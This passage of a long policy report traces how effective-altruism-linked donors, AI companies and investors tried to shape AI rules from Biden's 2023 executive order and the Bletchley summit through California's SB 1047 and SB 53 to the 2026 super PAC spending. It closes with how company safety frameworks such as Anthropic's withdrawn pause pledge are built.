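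Ethics specialists objected to the arrangement itself, regardless of whether it had changed any legislation. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts through an arm's-length foundation.

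Levine called the idea that money motivated the donors or their grantees "misguided", and Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic stake would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. These replies address financial interests, but Stretton's objection also covers a funder's policy goals, and Open Philanthropy had published policy goals of its own.

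### RAND and the executive order

The strongest case for donor influence on an actual rule involves the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both sums. The Daily Beast later gave a total of $25 million, which may include other grants. Matheny has long-standing ties to effective altruism. He had worked in Biden's White House and, according to VentureBeat, was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023.

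In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the proposal was not yet final. Open Philanthropy made the first of the 2023 grants the same month, when the proposal was already circulating. The grant is therefore very unlikely to have given Alstott the idea, and looks more like support for someone who already held the donor's views.

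Biden's order, signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training, on who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and on the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report too. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, who had to comply would depend on computing power until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ training operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached the higher figure, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

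Politico reported in December that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. According to Best of AI, the report relied on an AI researcher and a recording. Hiday acknowledged that RAND staff had taken part, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND exists to do research and share it. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, said that Matheny had admitted RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Cruz also said that RAND had reportedly supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules, and that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate panel that September.

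The letter is a hostile source. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and his account of the drafting mostly repeats Politico's. The six matching recommendations are also weaker evidence than they look. Alstott testified six weeks before Biden signed, when officials were probably well into the drafting, so he may have been recommending things the White House already intended to do.

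Politico's source, whom Liberty Nation quotes, called RAND an "influence operation". The source objected that RAND had been the first to recommend key provisions, when it should have helped the administration carry out its own priorities. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what officials wanted before RAND became involved. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that American officials had been tracking AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles".

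But some of the officials came from the same network. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under freedom-of-information law to show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown centre Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying a White House official. Buchanan said that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often pick people who already agree with them.

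There is therefore good evidence that RAND took part in the drafting, but the claim that grants changed its advice is an inference. Hiday said that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing RAND's work. According to CryptoRank, at least one employee told an all-staff meeting that October that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for objectivity. Another RAND researcher, Marek Posard, publicly called effective altruism a distraction for AI policy.

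Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, replied that limits on who may build "risky" AI would favour the current leaders. Levine's argument works for the reporting rule, because a start-up below the threshold had nothing to report. It is weaker for licensing, because a challenger trying to catch up would need permission before it could compete.

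### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 a British government white paper briefly dismissed existential risk from AI as high impact but low probability. By the autumn Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had a Frontier AI Taskforce and was preparing to host a summit at Bletchley Park on the most advanced models. Critics attributed the change to the influence of effective altruism, but the government denied this.

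Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) listed taskforce members' personal ties to effective altruism. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. Paul Christiano, a former Open Philanthropy adviser who had once shared a house with Karnofsky, was also a member. His research centre was one of the government's technical partners for the summit.

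The same article reported as many ties to industry. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken several million dollars from Google, which owns DeepMind. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak could have picked up his concern from any of these people, or from the scientists' open letters in the news that spring. The grants and appointments in Britain are on record, but any claim that they shaped the summit's agenda is a guess.

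The taskforce promised to apply the department's usual policy on conflicts of interest, but the department did not explain to Byline Times what this meant in practice. Two years later Sunak applied to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's official advice, *BUSINESS APPOINTMENT APPLICATION* (2025). The 2025 job is weak evidence of why he called a summit in 2023, although it looks bad.

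Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that the summit produced a promise, with few details, that AI companies would give governments early access to their models. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill recorded complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus", but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

### Other donors and lobbies

Outside groups had paid for government staff before. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also fund technical fellows in Congress. The comparison is sound, though Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* shows that Horizon has given money to both. A closer parallel is Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, which indirectly paid staff at the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested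 in AI companies (Winters 2022, *Playing Both Sides*).

Technology investors had a more visible success. The Daily Herald reported that a supper club led by Jacob Helberg, which later received money from Peter Thiel's venture firm, grew into a lobby that helped draft and promote the 2024 law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

| Source of money | People with access | Text at issue | Evidence that they shaped it |
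|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, through Horizon | Fellows in Senate offices | Licensing plan, 2023 | None public |
| Open Philanthropy, through RAND | Matheny and Alstott | Biden's order, 2023 | RAND admits taking part; drafts reported |
| Donors linked to the movement, in Britain | Krueger and Christiano | Summit agenda, 2023 | Circumstantial |
| Schmidt Futures | White House science staff | No particular text | None cited |
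| Technology investors | Helberg's group | TikTok law, 2024 | Reported help with drafting |

Open Philanthropy used the ordinary methods of a Washington donor but funded an unusually large share of one small field. A senator's aide who wanted a second opinion on AI risk in 2023 could have asked RAND, CSET or the Center for a New American Security, all of which had Open Philanthropy grants. Each says it reaches its own conclusions, and CSET also studies harms that AI is already causing. But an aide who heard similar advice from all three could easily have mistaken it for independent agreement.

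### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias, surveillance and lost privacy, objected instead that the movement's money and organisation were drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Venkatasubramanian thought that Congress would take only "one shot" at AI before losing interest, so any time it spent on extinction would be taken from other problems. Müller and Spielkamp trace the focus on extinction to the movement's expected-value reasoning, which lets even a small chance of extinction outweigh any present injustice. They add that companies can easily accept a concern that threatens none of their current products.

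In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the grievances of people worried about extinction from AI and those of their critics, and warn against treating them as two teams. People worried about extinction sometimes deny that they have more resources than their critics, and they also object that critics dismiss the danger without sound arguments. The two groups still support many of the same policies, and neither trusts technology companies to regulate themselves.

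The best numbers come from Silva and Serena Oduro, who used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety, share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics, share of all papers | about 5% | 6.0% |

Ethics research almost quadrupled and roughly kept its share of a fast-growing field, so safety research did not replace it. The critics' case is stronger for the machine-learning and language conferences, where the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. These counts can't show how much ethics research there would have been without the boom in safety research.

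Silva and Oduro found that AI ethics and AI safety papers cover different subjects. Seventy-eight percent of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 11 percent of safety abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities. Part of the gap arises because the classification counts most work on social bias as ethics. The safety papers also rarely focused on catastrophe, with only 28 mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave.

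Papers don't measure what legislators pay attention to, and the evidence on that is mixed. The British summit fits the critics' complaint, since the government limited it to frontier models. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, does not fit it, because it also said that employers should not use AI in ways that undermine workers' rights or encourage undue surveillance. The critics' argument about attention is stronger than the one about money, because legislators' time is scarcer than donors' money, and a donor who wants to prevent extinction would probably not otherwise have funded research on biased hiring software.

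Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in a 2024 paper that Silva draws on. They trace much of AI safety to a "TESCREAL bundle" of seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those ideologies to the eugenics movement and its ranking of people by intelligence. Their opponents reply that the label lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The history is a fair reason to ask whose injuries the field counts as catastrophes, but it can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, because that depends on what the systems can do.

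### After the order's revocation

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he issued another order that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the testing requirements. RAND researchers had warned in a 2024 paper, which Cruz's letter quotes, that Biden's order "could be overturned by a new president". They recommended that Congress consider something more permanent, but Congress had not acted.

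British policy lasted better. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024) described how the Labour government elected in July 2024 moved its emphasis from safety towards using AI in Britain. But by then the taskforce had become a permanent institute, which was still launching AI alignment research a year later.

Some of the order's substance returned in Washington in 2026 with different backers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials saw it as a national-security risk. In May, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported that the administration was about to adopt ideas it had attacked. According to the Revolving Door Project, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks then reportedly persuaded Trump to drop a draft order, and he brought back a weaker version.

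Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, describe it as a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. Agencies use classified tests to decide which models it covers, and developers may then give the government access 30 days before release, according to Haug Partners. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) noted that the order focuses on cybersecurity and national security and imposes no formal requirements on developers.

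These events suggest that the donors had real but limited influence. Their grants helped place knowledgeable people in offices where they could quickly supply a text when officials wanted one, but did not build enough support in Congress for that text to survive an election. A hostile administration later accepted a weaker form of early testing because of what one model could do, and three well-connected technology figures reportedly got the draft softened.

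The influence may also take longer than one presidential term to appear. Years of funded research kept the idea of testing models before release ready for use. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for potential donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Most are probably still early in their careers.

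## California's AI bills and the money on both sides

Congress never turned Biden's rules into law, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter set of its own, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill that February. It passed by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year later.

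Capture theory predicts that large firms want regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. If that is right, the leading AI companies should have supported SB 1047. This is easy to check because most of them took a public position.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who trained such a model further, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would only rise with inflation. A start-up that spent a few million dollars adapting another company's model would therefore have had none of a developer's duties.

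Developers above the thresholds would have had to:

- secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training began;
- test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
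- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little human oversight, as well as other similarly serious harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

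The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop.

Two provisions of the bill would have made regulatory capture harder. One would have barred members of the board that approved new thresholds from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The other planned a public computing cluster, which would have helped researchers and start-ups that could not afford their own, though the legislature would have had to fund it separately.

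### The Center for AI Safety's part

In California, a bill's "sponsor" can be an outside group that promotes it and often writes much of the text. SB 1047's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, wrote in the online magazine Pirate Wires that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it. He concluded that CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name". The newsletter From the New World, which also opposed the bill, reprinted the passage.

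Ball also quoted Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at CAIS, who said that the centre set up its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for a body that could do more direct policy work. So Wiener sought this advice at least as much as CAIS pressed it on him. Even so, SB 1047 is a much clearer case of influence than the Horizon fellowships, because people whose organisation depended heavily on Open Philanthropy helped write a bill that passed both houses of the largest state's legislature. Ball's account doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for the bill or chose any of its wording.

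In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Critics said that he stood to profit from a law requiring developers to test their models and hire auditors. In response, Hendrycks gave up his shares, saying he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to do the same.

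Outsiders can't easily value shares in such a young company, and he gave his up only after the story broke, so he may have acted mainly to protect the bill. Still, he no longer had a stake by the time the legislature voted. The critics were right that he should have disclosed the company earlier, but he probably didn't write the bill to enrich it. He had been warning about catastrophic AI for years before Gray Swan existed. Another Gray Swan founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board that August, while OpenAI was campaigning against the bill.

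### Who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it

| Company or investor | Would the bill probably have regulated it? | Position in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Against |
| Google | Yes | Against |
| Meta | Yes | Against |
| Anthropic | Yes | Benefits "likely" exceed costs, after amendments |
| xAI | Yes | Its owner, Elon Musk, in favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | No, but they invest in AI companies | Against |

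The largest companies fought the bill, so the simple version of capture theory fails here. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should be federal. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for a licensing system. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred one federal rule to fifty state ones, but supporting a federal law was also easier because none was close to passing.

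Meta had a more specific reason to object. It let anyone download its leading models, and the bill required developers to consider whether other people could modify a model to do harm. A company can block many such changes if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights. The bill would therefore have burdened Meta more than Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights. This gives critics who suspect Anthropic of seeking an advantage a better argument than the usual claim that the bill would have hurt start-ups, most of which would never have reached the thresholds.

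Anthropic's requests do not fit that suspicion well. In a July 2024 letter to the legislature, it proposed that the state punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of policing their precautions in advance, and that Wiener drop his plan for a new regulator. The April version of the bill, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have established a state entity to oversee the development of these models. The final text gave a much smaller role to a nine-member board inside an existing agency. Wiener had also limited, but not removed, the state's power to fine companies before any harm occurred. On 21 August Dario Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

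These amendments made the bill less demanding for Google and OpenAI as well as for Anthropic, so a company trying to handicap its rivals would have had little reason to ask for them. A company could have wanted them to limit its own costs, or because it thought it was too early to write detailed rules. The letters are therefore evidence against the idea that Anthropic was using SB 1047 to keep competitors out, but they are weak evidence that it was putting safety ahead of its own convenience.

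The investors' campaign was less careful with the facts. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution listed this among many "misrepresentations" of the bill. The rumour had some basis, because early drafts required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Wiener removed that provision, leaving only civil penalties.

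Newsom came close to calling the bill theatre in his veto message. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. A law that met these objections would have covered more companies, which is the opposite of what the start-up investors wanted. Newsom had also heard from Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. Nobody outside his office can say which argument decided the matter, but most of the industry had asked him for a veto.

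### SB 53 and the $500 million threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Their June 2025 report recommended that the state begin with transparency, and Wiener wrote much of the report into SB 53. Anthropic later hired Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment came too late to explain his advice, but it will not reassure anyone who worries about people moving between regulators and the companies they regulate.

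| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Yes | No |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
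| Fines | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53. Zeff reported that OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against it, saying they would prefer uniform federal rules. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law required little new work from it. OpenAI and Google published similar documents, so the law can't have hurt them much either. SB 53 was too mild to give Anthropic an important advantage or demand an important sacrifice.

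The fines are also small. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, from October 2025, Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, which is $1 million every 75 minutes. A large developer that obeys SB 53 will do so mostly for its reputation and its relations with the state.

Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported this exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. The company did help to shape the law, as its critics say, but here it asked for the law to cover fewer of its competitors. The exemption is slightly narrower than he suggested, because a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about critical incidents, whatever its revenue.

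Opponents reply that a threshold only postpones the burden. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, while Anthropic, at $7 billion, would spend 0.07 percent. Venture investors make most of their money from the few start-ups that become very large, so a law that exempts companies only while they are small still affects the investments they care about most. Opponents also worry that fifty states will each write a slightly different law and that smaller companies will struggle to keep track.

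Even so, $5 million is a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. People who want stricter rules have a more serious complaint, which is that revenue is a poor measure of who is dangerous, even though it is a good measure of who can afford to comply. A well-funded laboratory with no product may have almost no revenue and still train a very dangerous model.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and might harm smaller companies. Bores answered that he had designed it to exclude them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat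 violations.

### David Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of what AI might become. Sacks argued that Anthropic's lobbying was damaging the start-up ecosystem.

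He had begun making this argument months earlier. Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him on a podcast in May 2025. He accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but he thought Anthropic exaggerated them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda.

Amodei replied a week after the October post, without naming Sacks. He wrote that Anthropic had always preferred a federal standard, and supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Earlier that year the company had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. He also said it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

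That last point is only a partial answer to the charge. Anthropic could want start-ups that build apps on Claude to prosper, because they are customers, and still want start-ups that train their own large models to fail, because they are competitors. The revenue exemption is a better answer, since it protects both kinds.

Sacks's account also fits poorly with the order of events. Wiener and CAIS began the California campaign, and Anthropic's first intervention was to ask for a weaker bill. Zeff added that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. This is fair, though Anthropic may have misjudged how hostile the response would be.

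In August 2026 Sacks criticised proposals for federal testing of models before release, a subject that Anthropic's draft bill that year also addressed. He called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture". His argument is stronger against such a system than against SB 53, because challengers would have to wait for permission to release their models, as they would under licensing.

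### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the same week as Sacks's post, OpenAI had to explain why it had subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its nonprofit mission. Kwon said that after Musk sued, several organisations had also opposed the company's restructuring, which "raised transparency questions about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

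The suspicion had some basis. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and another subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, had taken $10 million from Musk a decade earlier. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, and Kwon's reason doesn't explain that request well, because Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the bill.

Nathan Calvin, who had moved from CAIS to become Encode's general counsel, replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had gone far beyond asking about Musk and wanted to know whom the Midas Project had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Some OpenAI staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great"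 and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The subpoenas frightened people, whether or not OpenAI meant them to. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted that week would speak only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. OpenAI, like many critics of effective altruism, had treated agreement as a sign of coordination. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group that OpenAI did not subpoena, pointed out that much of the movement is also very critical of Musk's AI company.

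### The election money

Both sides then took the argument into the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws (preemption). A few months later, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First to oppose it.

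Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network. Announcing the first $20 million in February, Anthropic (2026) said the group would promote transparency, chip export controls and rules on the most urgent risks, and would oppose preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as election money. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it said neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

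The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action gave $1 million to the network's super PACs on 24 February, twelve days after Anthropic announced its first gift, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a tracker based on official filings. That million may well have come from another donor, but outsiders can't check because the group does not have to name its donors.

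| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40M, to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei and five colleagues, $3.2M | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50M; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25M |
| Reported income of the super PACs | $12.9M | About $76M |
| Election spending, from filings | $23.3M by 22 October | $37.3M by 22 November |
| Election spending, from post-election reports | Over $63M | At least $54M |
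| Spent on Alex Bores's race | $13.2M for him | $8.2M against him |
| Backed candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* says that the network raised $80.8 million, but this appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the main committee and again when that committee passed it to an affiliate called Think Big. NOTUS reported the transfer. Counting that money once gives a total of about $76 million, close to the $75.98 million that the main committee alone had reported by mid-October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Super PACs report their advertising much faster than their income, which is probably why Public First's committees seem to have spent more than they received.

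The higher spending figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own figure. These figures may include issue advertising and transfers to other committees, which the tracker leaves out. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). If that sum did not include Anthropic's second gift, the company has supplied at most 40 percent of the group's money. Most of the rest comes from donors whose names are not public.

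Leading the Future works with a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not disclose its donors either. It also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in Manhattan where Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) bases these figures on official filings. More of the money spent on the race supported Bores than opposed him, but he lost to Micah Lasher in June. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Greg Brockman, the company's president, cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

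Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November.

### What the money says about motive

A large donation shows that a company cares about the result, but the company may be motivated by fear of a catastrophe or by an expectation that the new rules will help its business. Anthropic's $40 million was less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue at the rate Amodei gave in October 2025, so the company could afford the gifts with either motive. Anthropic said in February that the policies were not for its own benefit, since they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". They would bring more scrutiny, but a company that already meets a standard can still gain when the law forces its rivals to meet it too.

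The employees' personal gifts are somewhat better evidence of conviction. Someone who owns 0.1 percent of Anthropic and gives $500,000 would earn it back through their shares only if the gift raised the company's value by $500 million, which is a lot to expect from advertisements in a few congressional races. Someone who owns 5 percent of a company would earn back the same gift if the company's value rose by $10 million. Founders and large investors have stakes closer to 5 percent, so a financial motive is more plausible for Amodei and Brockman than for an ordinary engineer.

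Leading the Future's donors have an obvious interest in light regulation. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, including OpenAI. But Andreessen has argued for years that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and he may believe it as firmly as Amodei believes the opposite. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election, mainly to Republicans, so less than half of it went to Leading the Future.

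Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million to defeat a man whose law, in a form OpenAI had already accepted, carries a maximum fine of $3 million. The network can't have been trying to save on fines. It was more likely warning other legislators, a method Sledge traces to the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might win the goodwill of candidates who were certain to win.

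Candidates did not always side with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Anthropic's position has also changed. In 2024 it asked Wiener to limit the state's power to act before a disaster. In July 2026, when announcing its second gift, it said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The company says AI has become more dangerous in the meantime, citing the thousands of serious software flaws that its Claude Mythos model found. But Anthropic has also become far richer, and can bear the cost of strict rules much more easily than it could in 2024.

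## Company safety frameworks and the pause pledge Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Four months later, Dario Amodei publicly called for governments to have the power to block model releases. The policy was the first of the safety frameworks in which AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some critics concluded from the withdrawal that such promises had never been worth anything.

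### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules that a company writes before it needs them. Anthropic's original rule on chemical and biological weapons worked like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability. Here the threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon of catastrophic power.
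2. It tests its models for that capability as they improve.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, stricter safeguards apply. These include filters on dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops training until they are.

Without the last step, a framework only describes what the company hopes to do.

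### Where the idea came from

ARC Evals, the evaluation team at Paul Christiano's research centre, did much of the early work. Beth Barnes led the team, which later became METR. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with helping to develop it. Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, argued publicly for the approach, which he later called "if-then commitments".

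People close to effective altruism largely invented the safety framework, and Anthropic, which has many ties to them, adopted it first. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments got many more companies to promise such frameworks, and firms with no obvious connection to the movement, such as Microsoft and Cohere, now have them too. Some people in the movement disliked the idea from the start, because it let companies keep building more powerful models until a danger was close.

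### The pledge and its early revisions

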